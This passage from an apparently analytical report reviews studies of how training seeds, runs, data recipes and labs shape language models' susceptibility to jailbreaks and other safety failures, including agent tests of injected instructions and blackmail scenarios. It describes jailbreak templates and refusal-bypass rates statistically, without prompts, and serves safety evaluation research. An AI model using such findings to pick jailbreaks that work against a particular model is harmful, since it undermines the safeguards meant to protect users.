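The starting weights and the order of the data are random, but the seed fixes both. The hardware adds variation that the seed doesn't control. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 comes to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts that don't always finish in the same order, so the same program with the same seed can produce slightly different weights.

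These differences grow during training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started three runs of a model with 1 billion parameters from the same seed, code and settings. The runs' weights differed by about 2.5 millionths of their overall size after the first training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. The researchers then repeated the training of an existing model with the same seed for all 69,369 steps. The distance between the final weights of the rerun and the original was 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. The rerun predicted unseen text about as well as the original, so the usual measure of pretraining quality did not reveal that the models were different.

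Researchers have to test two models to find out whether they behave differently. The distance between their weights isn't enough to tell, because many settings of the weights can produce similar behaviour.

### Which jailbreaks work

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's trained refusals. Chang and colleagues asked whether two models pretrained separately on the same data, then given the same safety training, would fail on the same jailbreaks. They began with DataDecide, a collection from the US research institute Ai2 that includes three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes. The recipes differ in how the data is sourced, filtered and mixed, and each run covers 100 billion tokens (pieces of text). The researchers post-trained every base model twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples. Post-training began with worked examples, including refusals,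 and continued with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. This produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, which comes to about 9.6 million answers. A judge model, WildGuard, marked each answer as a refusal or not. Every model thus had a profile of 3,212 non-refusal rates, and the researchers correlated the profiles of every pair of models. With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so they applied a standard correction:

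corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂),

where r is the raw correlation and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the models' reliabilities, meaning how well each profile would agree with a fresh profile of the same model. On the study's main recipe, models from one pretraining run had a raw correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of around 0.945, which gives 0.930/0.945 ≈ 0.984.

Across all 25 recipes, two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 on average (95% interval 0.982 to 0.985), compared with 0.811 (0.804 to 0.817) for two models from different runs of the same recipe and 0.779 (0.766 to 0.788) for two models from different recipes. Changing the run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three correlations were in the same order for every recipe. Data had a larger effect for one heavily filtered version of the web dataset DCLM,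 where changing the recipe lowered the correlation by 0.146, almost as much as changing the run.

Much of the agreement between unrelated models arises because nearly every model refuses the crudest requests and complies with the strongest jailbreaks. To remove this shared pattern, the researchers used 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates (reusable wrappers for any request). For each model, they estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both. The remainders correlated at 0.946 within a run, 0.421 between runs of the same recipe and 0.365 between recipes. The weaknesses that neither the template nor the request explains are therefore mostly specific to a model's training run.

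The jailbreak template that worked best on one model was also the best on another model from the same run in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on the other model 2% of the time within a run and 25% of the time between runs. A lab that retrains a model on the same data therefore can't assume that its old list of dangerous jailbreaks still applies. The success of one particular jailbreak is also weak evidence against the data recipe, because it might have failed on a model from another run.

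Errors by the judge could account for some of this pattern. Models from the same run often write nearly identical answers, so a judge that misreads one is likely to misread the other, making the models look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand, from four models and 100 prompts, without knowing which model wrote an answer or how the judge had marked it. On these answers, the correlation within a run was higher than the correlation between runs by 0.156 using the human labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) and by 0.203 using the judge's. The judge's errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but its size is uncertain from the human labels alone.

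### Repeating a run with its own seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether the seed causes the differences between runs, and so whether a lab could remove them by reusing it. They pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its original seed, which took about four days on eight GPUs each time. After post-training, the three models that shared a seed correlated with one another at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for different runs of that recipe and 0.985 for models from one run. Reusing the seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between different runs and a single run. On harmless prompts, the same-seed runs agreed with each other slightly less than ordinary runs did.

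Two further runs shared either the starting weights or the data order with an existing model. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 for models that shared neither, so sharing only one of them had no detectable effect.

Post-training was far more repeatable. The researchers post-trained twelve models again from the same base model and with the same seed, but changed how the GPUs divided up the work. The new models correlated with the old ones at 0.9999, and refusal rates on the various tests moved by at most 2.2 percentage points. This is probably because post-training moves the weights only a short way from a shared starting point.

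To estimate the counterfactual effect of one post-training choice on a particular model, a lab can fix the seed, drop the choice and train again. With a pretraining choice, the rerun would differ from the original in its specific weaknesses even if the lab changed nothing. The lab would have to compare several runs with the choice and several without, which gives only an average effect. Software settings that force a fixed order of calculation might prevent this variation, but these runs did not use them.

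### Recognising a run by its failures

Because each run has its own weaknesses, a model's failures can reveal which run it came from. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference. They matched the other model from each run to the reference with the most similar profile, and all 75 matches were correct. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% were correct on average. Identifying the recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder. The same method succeeded for 24 of 50 models, though guessing would have succeeded for only about two.

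Such a fingerprint could help show that two products were built on the same base model when a company doesn't disclose whose model it adapted. It works well only if the safety training is the same. With different safety data, the researchers still matched all twelve models they tried to the right run using the full set of prompts, but the differences were small. The correct run correlated at 0.530 on average, and the best wrong one at 0.501. With 50 prompts, the success rate fell to 14%. The method also works only if the true source is among the candidates.

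### How often models fail

The correlations don't measure how often a model fails overall. Two models would correlate perfectly even if one complied 10 percentage points more often than the other on every prompt. Chang and colleagues therefore also compared average non-refusal rates. WildGuard had counted many refusals as compliance. In a sample of answers from across the 150 models, it classified 55% as non-refusals, while human labellers classified 30% that way. After correction, the average model failed to refuse 28% of the time, and the recipes' averages ranged from 25% to 35%.

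The researchers then split the variance of these rates between the models into three components, shown here beside the correlations.

| What differs between models | Correlation when this and everything above it differ | Share of variance in failure rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed | 0.984 | 19% (11% to 37%) |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 32% (16% to 59%) |
| Data recipe | 0.779 | 49% (12% to 70%) |

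The recipe makes little difference to which prompts work, but it accounts for the largest estimated share of the variation in how often they work. Both results can hold because a new run mostly changes which prompts work against a model. If 300 prompts become more effective and 300 others become less effective by the same amount, the model's profile changes a great deal but its average stays the same. The run is therefore the first place to look for why a particular jailbreak worked on a particular model, though there is more reason to look at the data when explaining why one model fails more often than another.

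Even for failure rates, the intervals are too wide to establish that the recipe matters more than the run. The ranking also depends on the judge and the measure. With a different judge, Qwen3Guard, the recipe accounted for 23% of the variance, the run for 49% and the post-training seed for 28%. When WildGuard judged whether answers were harmful instead of whether they were refusals, the recipe's share rose to 64%. For refusals of harmless requests, the recipe's share was 12% and the run's was 72%. In all these cases, the run and the seed together account for at least a third of the variance.

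### Ranking two recipes from one model each

Training one model on each of two recipes can give the wrong answer about which recipe produces models that fail less often. Chang and colleagues made every such comparison their data allowed, 36 for each of the 300 pairs of recipes, and checked each result against the averages of all six models per recipe. The order was wrong in 23.4% of the single-model comparisons (17.6% to 29.3%).

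The size of the variance components explains why. By the judge's uncorrected scores, recipe averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Pretraining runs added a standard deviation of 2.7 points within a recipe, and post-training seeds another 2.1. A single model therefore typically lies √(2.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.4 points from its recipe's average, so the error is as large as the differences that the researcher wants to detect. If recipe averages and errors both follow a normal distribution, the chance of a wrong order is

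arctan(σ(model) / σ(recipe)) / π,

where σ(model) is the typical error of one model and σ(recipe) is the spread of the recipe averages. With 3.4 and 3.5 this gives about 25%. The observed figure is a little lower, probably because the six-model averages include the very models under comparison.

Ranking two recipes by one model each goes wrong most often when the recipes hardly differ. It put 45% of the closest pairs in the wrong order, which is little better than chance. The error rate was 15% for pairs at least 2 points apart and under 1% for the most distant pairs. Three pretraining runs per recipe would cut the typical error from 3.4 points to 2.0. The same arithmetic applies when comparing one model from each of two leading labs, but nobody has published how much those labs' results vary between training runs.

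### Seeds in fine-tuning, and in larger models

When a business adapts a model to its own needs, chance also affects how safe the result is. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary question-and-answer data with no safety content. They repeated each training five times with different seeds, then tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. The widest gap among about forty combinations of model, data, training length and sampling setting was for a Llama model, which complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. A typical gap would be smaller, and some of this one came from randomness in the answers themselves.

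Yet fine-tuning made every model substantially more compliant, whatever the seed. A different seed could have changed a researcher's estimate of the damage, or which of two similar remedies looked better, but not the conclusion that fine-tuning had done damage. The training data also mattered, since compliance rose far less when Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions.

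Evidence from larger models is scarce, and the best recent example concerns accuracy instead of safety. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a reasoning test. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or training method, and they had spent weeks interpreting those smaller differences. The share of answers that ignored the requested format also varied, from 3% to 41%, but all three models reasoned in Greek throughout. At least for this kind of fine-tuning, the seed still affects larger models, though some behaviours are much more stable than others.

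### The last data before post-training

Chance differences between runs are easy to confuse with the effects of small choices that nobody recorded. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters. They trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, about 1% of the amount used to train the model up to then. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. They then trained all six copies on the same worked examples, which included refusals. At that point, the two copies described above scored within about one point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions.

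The two copies diverged when Lu and colleagues trained them further with DPO on helpfulness data. The web copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The difference of 8.2 points had a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds, so the seed can't plausibly account for it. The order of the texts also mattered. The average loss was about 36 points when web text came after the safety text, and 21 when it came before. A team in charge of the last stage could therefore be blamed for a loss of refusals that depended partly on an earlier team's training data, even though the model had passed its tests at the handover.

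The effect may be small in leading models, which are trained on far more text. The safety copy's advantage was about 9 points when the 500 million tokens came after 49 billion others, 3 points after 504 billion and half a point after 4 trillion. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests. All six copies came from the same pretraining run, and their seeds varied only the later stages. A second family of models, Pythia, showed a difference in the same direction, but its copies were less well matched at the start.

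Lu and colleagues also provide some of the little evidence on seeds in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. They rewarded the web and safety copies for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies scored 59% on the task, and their scores varied by half a point or less between seeds. Training also had the side effect of reducing refusals, by 16.9 points for the web copy and 6.1 for the safety copy. This loss varied much more between seeds, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.3 points, compared with only 0.8 and 0.1 under DPO. Perhaps seeds matter least for what training directly teaches and more for its side effects. The Greek models fit this idea, since every reasoning example they saw was in Greek, but three seeds per condition are too few to establish it.

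### When safety training outweighs the run

Deliberate safety training can have much larger effects than all this variation. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model and a defender model against each other, while making the attacker vary its strategies and the defender practise against old attacks. With a defender that started as Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of a standard set of jailbreaks fell from 70.1% to 6.8%. It fell from 58.3% to 7.5% for a model with 14 billion parameters, and from 65.9% to 11.8% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The 63-point drop for Qwen2.5-7B is seven times the widest gap between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

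Chance could plausibly explain some of the differences between good methods. On the 14-billion-parameter model, an earlier method called MAGIC reached 7.6%, against 7.5% for DACE, and another seed could easily reverse that order. On the smaller Qwen model the gap was 13 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Similarly, chance is unlikely to explain a large difference between a lab that invests heavily in safety training and one that does almost none, but it could determine which of two labs ranks higher when both use similar methods with similar care.

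Chang and colleagues found that safety data can have more effect than the pretraining run even on which jailbreaks work. They replaced the 110,800 safety examples in their post-training with the same number from other public sources. On the main recipe, the average non-refusal rate, as scored by the judge, fell from 49% to 25%. Two models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data correlated at only 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety data. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Almost all of the drop in correlation came from prompts in the WildJailbreak collection, and the removed data had included training examples from that collection. On the other jailbreaks, models from the same run still correlated at 0.821. The run therefore has the larger effect when post-training is held fixed, which is rarely true of models from different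 labs.

### Small models from one pipeline

The largest models in the main experiment had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. The training run also had an effect at 150 and 300 million parameters, but there was no clear trend with size from which to project the effect in larger models. The effect was larger in the smaller models when WildGuard labelled the refusals, but smaller when Qwen3Guard did. Larger models have been trained repeatedly, but this takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten models of 7 billion parameters, at about 15,000 GPU-hours each, to study variation in ordinary benchmarks.

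Other collections of repeated runs don't fill the gap, because their models weren't trained to refuse. PolyPythias covers fifty pretraining runs of small language models. MultiBERTs repeats the pretraining of BERT, an older kind of model that analyses text, and combines it with repeated fine-tuning. Changing the pretraining seed in BERT models added less disagreement on individual answers than changing the fine-tuning seed, the reverse of what Chang and colleagues found for jailbreaks. However, the pretraining seed did affect measures of social bias. How much the run matters evidently depends on the behaviour, so the jailbreak results may not apply to deception or reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

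Labs also choose which models to release. If a lab tests several candidates and discards the worst, its released models will vary less in their measured failure rates than its training runs do. This selection would do little about weaknesses the tests miss, so two released models could have equal scores and still fail on different jailbreaks.

Finally, all 150 models came from one family of pretraining runs and one post-training pipeline, so the lab term in the nested model was the same for all of them. The figures of 49%, 32% and 19% are therefore shares of only the variation within that pipeline. If differences between labs doubled the total variance, each share would halve.

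## How much models differ between labs and within them

Estimating the lab term in the nested model requires models from several labs. Labs usually release one run of each recipe, so outsiders can't separate the variation within a lab into recipe differences, run differences and measurement error. For many behaviours, the differences between labs are about as large as those between one lab's models, or larger. But the studies cover few labs, and the models they tested also differ in size, age and ability.

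### Fourteen rankings of five labs

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six labs on 18 behavioural dimensions. Each test item is a short passage with a blank, which the model fills with one of five options that span a scale. On 14 dimensions, one end of the scale is a defined fault, such as overconfidence, false balance (giving weak and strong evidence equal standing) or one of several kinds of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The other four have no correct answer and measure leanings, for example on economic inequality.

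Bosnjakovic ranked the five labs that took part in every test on each of the 14 dimensions, then measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's coefficient of concordance:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where n is the number of labs, m is the number of rankings, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the labs' rank totals from their average. W is 1 if every ranking is the same and averages 1/m, here 0.07, if the rankings are random. The result was 0.527, with a p-value of 6 in a million. Anthropic had the fewest faults with an average rank of 1.64, followed by OpenAI (2.29), Mistral (2.79), Google (3.79) and Meta (4.50).

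The leanings showed no such agreement (W = 0.289, p = 0.48). Bosnjakovic concludes that labs differ consistently in how well their models resist faults, but not in ideology. The conclusion about ideology is weak because only three of the four leanings had results for all five labs. With three rankings, even a W of 0.527 would have given a p-value of about 0.18.

Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. On moral sycophancy, the labs' averages ranged from 1.48 for Anthropic to 2.03 for Meta on a five-point scale. On a dimension about choosing to avoid conflict over telling the truth, all five labs' averages were between 2.22 and 2.29, yet that ranking counted as much towards W.

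Bosnjakovic also compared labs in pairs, and 79 of the 230 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations. The p-values for these comparisons are too low, as Bosnjakovic acknowledges, because they treat hundreds of answers from about three models per lab as independent. If answers from the same model correlate at ρ, then k answers carry as much information as

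k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 175 answers per model and a correlation of only 0.05, each model is worth 18 independent answers, and a lab with three models has 54 instead of 525.

With so few models, a single one can change a lab's rank. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, worsens Meta's average. Without it, Meta would rise from fifth to third on emotional sycophancy and false balance, though it would stay last on moral sycophancy and two other dimensions. Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B had less false balance than any of the three Anthropic models, even though Meta had the worst average of any lab. Bosnjakovic kept the small model in because customers who standardise on open-weight models would use it for cheap, routine work.

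### The same models behind every ranking

The 14 dimensions overlap. Five are forms of sycophancy, and two are the same false-balance scale scored in opposite directions. This overlap does not explain the agreement, because the rankings still agree after the five forms of sycophancy are merged into one ranking and the two false-balance scales into another. The nine remaining rankings have a W of 0.50 and a p-value of about 0.001.

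A more serious problem is that the same models answered the questions on every dimension. The p-value is valid only if, without lab effects, each dimension would rank the labs in an independent random order. If labs had no effect but some models were better than others at everything, a lab that happened to contribute a weak model would tend to rank low on every dimension, and the rankings would agree.

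The average rank correlation between two dimensions follows from W:

(mW − 1) / (m − 1) = (14 × 0.527 − 1) / 13 ≈ 0.49.

Agreement this strong would be typical even without any lab effect if individual models' scores on different dimensions were normally distributed and correlated at about 0.6. That correlation is plausible, since small models tend to do badly on many things at once. A fairer test would shuffle models between labs, keeping each model's scores together, and check whether the real grouping gives a higher W than most of the shuffled ones.

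*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) has the same problem in a simpler form. It ranked five open-weight models by how often they complied with harmful requests in several domains, such as surveillance and trafficking. All 21 correlations between pairs of domains were positive, and the paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at less than 5 in 10 million. That calculation treats the correlations as 21 independent coin tosses, but they all come from the same five models. One model that refuses nearly everything and another that refuses almost nothing would push all 21 correlations upward.

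A buyer choosing among these models can still use the rankings, because the reason one model is better doesn't matter to the buyer. The problem arises when someone uses a lab's rank to predict how well its next model will do.

### How much of the variation lies between labs

Bosnjakovic reports r, the ratio of the standard deviation of the labs' averages to the typical standard deviation of models within a lab. r ranges from 0.84 for false balance to 2.09 for moral sycophancy. Bosnjakovic doesn't calculate the ICC, the share of variance that lies between labs.

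Even labs with no effect would have different averages, because each average depends on which models the lab contributed. With three models per lab, this chance variation adds a third of the within-lab variance to the variance of the averages. Subtracting it gives

ICC ≈ (r² − 1/3) / (r² + 2/3),

or about 0.27 for false balance and 0.80 for moral sycophancy. If labs had no effect, r would be about 0.58 and the ICC zero.

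These figures are approximate, partly because not every lab contributed exactly three models. They are also probably too high. The standard deviation of only three models understates the true spread by about 11% on average, and correcting for this alone lowers the estimates to 0.18 and 0.76.

ICCs of 0.27 and 0.80 lead to different predictions about a lab's next model. If the lab's three models score well above the average of all labs, the best linear prediction for the next one keeps 53% of that advantage with an ICC of 0.27 and 92% with an ICC of 0.80.

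The small number of labs makes both estimates very uncertain. If lab averages follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and s² is the variance among six of them, then 5s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. It lies between 0.83 and 12.83 with 95% probability, so the interval for σ² runs from

5s²/12.83 ≈ 0.4s² to 5s²/0.83 ≈ 6s².

The true variance could therefore be less than half the estimate or six times as large. Even if the variation within labs were known exactly, the ICC would be this uncertain:

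| | False balance | Moral sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio r | 0.84 | 2.09 |
| Approximate ICC | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| ICC at the ends of the 95% interval | 0 to 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.96 |

More test items would not narrow the interval much, because its width depends on the number of labs. Even with 30 labs, the interval would run from 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate, and there are fewer than 30 leading labs. The interval matters for estimating how much labs differ in general, but comparing only these six requires more models from each lab.

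### Other tests, other orders

Labs can also change places from one test to another. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several tests on models that act as agents. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks with several steps, and InjecAgent measures whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material that its tools return. Averaging their published scores by lab, for labs with at least two models, gives the following (higher is safer):

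| Lab | Models | AgentHarm, average (range) | InjecAgent, average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2 | 0.76 (0.75–0.76) | 0.74 (0.60–0.88) |
| Meta | 3 | 0.69 (0.39–0.89) | 0.33 (0.31–0.35) |
| OpenAI | 6 | 0.51 (0.31–0.77) | 0.89 (0.87–0.94) |
| Mistral | 3 | 0.28 (0.24–0.35) | 0.64 (0.34–0.81) |

Meta ranks second on AgentHarm and last on InjecAgent. Its three models' scores span half the scale on AgentHarm but are almost identical on InjecAgent. Scoring rules partly explain these differences. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may inflate the score of Llama 3.1 8B, the highest at 0.89. InjecAgent excludes unusable answers, and Llama 3.1 8B gave usable answers to only 116 of 300 items.

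*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) also found that one underlying trait could not fully explain the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single trait accounted for 47% of the variation, and the best-fitting description needed three. One of the three was strictness. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to score worse on a test of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. A lab that makes its models stricter can therefore rise in one ranking and fall in another without its models getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

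Wang and colleagues also tested a larger group of 41 models from 12 labs on whether they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and on how well they resisted jailbreaks. The researchers adjusted the models' safety ranks for scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared the seven labs that had at least three models in the group. Differences between labs made up 51% of the remaining variation for blackmail and leaks, and 67% for jailbreaks.

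Some of that would be expected by chance, since sorting 33 models into seven groups at random would give about 19% on average. After correcting for this, the figures were 34% and 57%. Leaving out one lab at a time gave a range of 27% to 39% for the first figure and 41% to 69% for the second. Wang and colleagues present these figures as descriptions of the labs they tested and make no causal claim.

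The share of variation explained by model family can range from almost all to almost none, depending on what is measured. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 15 models from six families while they played assigned characters. Family accounted for 96% of the variation in how robust the models' moral judgements were, but how susceptible those judgements were to the character showed no family pattern.

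Some claims that models in the same family behave alike have weaker evidence. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusals are more stable within model families than across them, but its two tests of this gave p-values of 0.07 and 0.14.

### Compute, date and developer in capability scores

Research on capability has far more models to work with. The regression that Mertens and colleagues fitted to their 809 models has this form:

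ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + ε,

where y is a model's MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained about a particular model.

The researchers used the Shapley value to divide the regression's fit between compute, developer and period, which represents shared progress. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation, developer for 14% and period for about 7%, which left 47% unexplained. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45% and the unexplained share fell to 36%.

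The regression can also be used to express an advantage as an equivalent increase in compute. Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so a developer or model effect of size d is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(d/0.79). After controlling for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. That equals 1.27 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 30% to 60%. Models from the same lab can therefore perform very differently with the same compute.

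An analyst can apply the same method to safety by replacing the test score with a failure rate, keeping the terms for date and developer, and measuring how much variation is left over. Safety results can also differ widely between one developer's models, as the Meta models show. But the 14% figure doesn't carry over to safety. More compute reliably raises knowledge scores, whereas a lab can change how often a model refuses with a small amount of post-training. A higher capability score is also clearly better, while a higher refusal rate can be good or bad.

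The 809 models are also less independent than they look, because 770 of them came from 211 base models. Many developers had started from another lab's work, which is one of several ways that outcomes at different labs come to share causes.

### What a lab effect absorbs

Any difference between the tested models that an analyst leaves out can end up in the lab effect. For one such factor,

measured gap = gap due to the lab + (effect of the factor) × (difference in the factor between the labs' models).

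Suppose each new generation of models fails 4 percentage points less often, and one lab's tested models are half a generation newer on average. That lab will look 2 points safer even if its methods are no better.

Release date probably matters in Bosnjakovic's comparison. Across four labs, new major versions had fewer faults than their predecessors in 26 of 30 comparisons, while minor updates showed no consistent change. Size and price matter too. Anthropic's models included a flagship, but most of Google's came from its cheaper Flash line, so part of the gap between those two labs may be due to product tier. A regression can adjust for such differences only where the labs' models overlap in these characteristics. If one lab had released only small models and another only large ones, no calculation could separate the effect of size from the effect of the lab.

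The effects of product settings can also be mistaken for differences between labs. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models with different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer or customer places before a conversation. Every model had a stronger tendency to refuse when the prompt encouraged refusal than when it encouraged answering. The models' ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones changed less, and the direction of the change varied between models. A lab with a stricter default prompt could therefore look safer on a test that contains only harmful requests.

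Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, compared the effect of model family with that of the way people use a model. They gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models from seven families under six conditions. The models saw either the question alone, a clinician's explanation that supported the right answer, the same explanation with a distracting sentence, or one of three kinds of material retrieved from a reference source. A high-risk error was a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to serious harm if someone acted on it. Dangerous overconfidence was a wrong and clinically risky answer that the model gave consistently when asked repeatedly. The variation divided as follows:

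| Source of variation | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment condition | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| Model family | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| Family and condition in combination | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Remainder, including differences within families | 42% | 43% | 37% |

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety in this setting depends more on deployment than on the model. That conclusion relies heavily on the two conditions with the clinician's explanation, where high-risk errors averaged 2.6% and 3.5%, compared with 9.6% to 12.0% in the other four. The clinician wrote the explanation knowing the correct answer, so the researchers treat it as an upper limit and not as something a hospital could deploy.

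The variance of the condition averages is 13.3 squared percentage points across all six conditions but 0.8 across the four realistic ones. Without the clinician's explanation, the share due to deployment would fall from 45% to below 5%, and model family would probably matter more. The share depends on how much the conditions vary in the group under study, as with diet and phenylketonuria.

The explanation also made the models more alike, reducing the typical spread in high-risk errors within a family from 3.8 percentage points to 1.0. A good enough deployment can therefore shrink the differences between models that a lab effect would measure. Family is only a rough stand-in for lab here, since the study counts Google's Gemma and MedGemma as separate families.

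### Safety scores that track capability

Capability is the hardest of these factors to handle, because some safety tests largely measure it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the weighted sum of general benchmark results that captures the most variation between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the models' scores on safety benchmarks.

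Capability had a correlation of 0.82 with scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 with scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its correlation with resistance to sycophancy was −0.67, so more capable models tended to do worse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the same work, says that around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Their results imply that ranking labs by TruthfulQA would mostly have ranked them by capability.

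Later studies suggest that the relationship between safety and general ability depends on what the model has to do in the test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined agents are to act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found a positive relationship for agents that operate a computer over long tasks.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) shows how far two equally skilled models can differ in safety. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 both completed about 53% of ordinary phone tasks, but when they took a relevant action at a risky moment, Claude's was safe 88% of the time and MobileAgent's 31%. Across all eight models, skill and safe choices correlated at 0.24. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.81, which allows for a strong relationship in either direction.

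Wang and colleagues found that such correlations can be unstable. In their first 21 models, more capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −0.44. With 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, and both intervals included zero. For jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.34 as they added models.

Comparing models from the same lab removes differences between labs. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's real circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Two of Google's stronger Gemini models scored about 0.6 points higher than a weaker one on capability and at most 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. On this test, differences in capability are therefore unlikely to explain much of a gap between labs in avoiding harm.

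### When controlling for capability removes the effect

Adjusting for capability seems the obvious remedy, but a lab's choices also affect capability. Suppose that a lab filters its training data with unusual care. This lowers its model's failure rate by 4 percentage points directly and raises its capability score by 5 points. If each point of capability lowers the failure rate by another 0.6, then

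total effect = 4 + 5 × 0.6 = 7 percentage points.

An analyst who compares models of equal capability will find only 4, because adjusting for capability removes the other 3, which the lab's filtering also caused.

The adjusted figure can also overstate the benefit to the public for harms that take skill, such as a successful cyberattack. If each point of capability instead raises the failure rate by 0.6, the filtering lowers failures by only 4 − 3 = 1 point overall, but the adjusted figure is still 4.

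Whether to adjust for capability depends on the question. A buyer who wants to know which lab's models fail less often shouldn't adjust, because the buyer gets the model's capability along with its safety training. An analyst who wants to know whether a lab's safety work achieves anything beyond general progress has a reason to adjust. Computing power and release date are usually better controls than capability here, because data filtering and safety training don't change them, although a lab decides how much computing power to buy.

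Matching models on capability can also introduce a new difference. If two labs' models reach the same score but one lab used far less compute, that lab probably had better data or methods, which may themselves affect safety.

A standard regression fits one effect of capability on safety for all labs, but Wang and colleagues' data do not support this assumption. Capability correlated with avoiding blackmail and leaks at 0.59 among eight OpenAI models, −0.90 among five of Alibaba's Qwen models and −1.00 among four Mistral models. These groups are small, and chance may explain much of the contrast. But if the relationships do differ, no single number can describe the safety gap between two labs, because the gap depends on the level of capability at which an analyst compares them.

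## Failures that labs share through data, suppliers and infrastructure

Labs train on much of the same web text, learn from one another's models, buy from the same suppliers and run their models on the same chips. A failure can reach several labs through any of these. Analysts who compare labs usually treat each one as a separate source of evidence, and if they overlook the common source of a failure, they may blame the wrong lab or no one.

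### How a shared input misleads

Suppose six labs' models would each fail a test 20% of the time, and a contaminated dataset adds 10 percentage points to the failure rate of any model trained on it. If all six labs use the dataset, every model fails 30% of the time. The extra 10 points are hidden in the overall mean, and no lab appears to be at fault.

If only three labs use it, their models fail 30% of the time and the others 20%. A cause that adds β points at a share p of the labs adds

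β² × p × (1 − p)

to the variance between labs, which here is 10² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 squared points. An analyst who doesn't know about the dataset will count all 25 as lab effects and conclude that three labs have worse methods, when all that separates them from the rest is one purchase. Their record would also be a poor guide to their next models if they stopped using the dataset.

Copying causes a different problem. Suppose lab B trains on the outputs of lab A's model, so that

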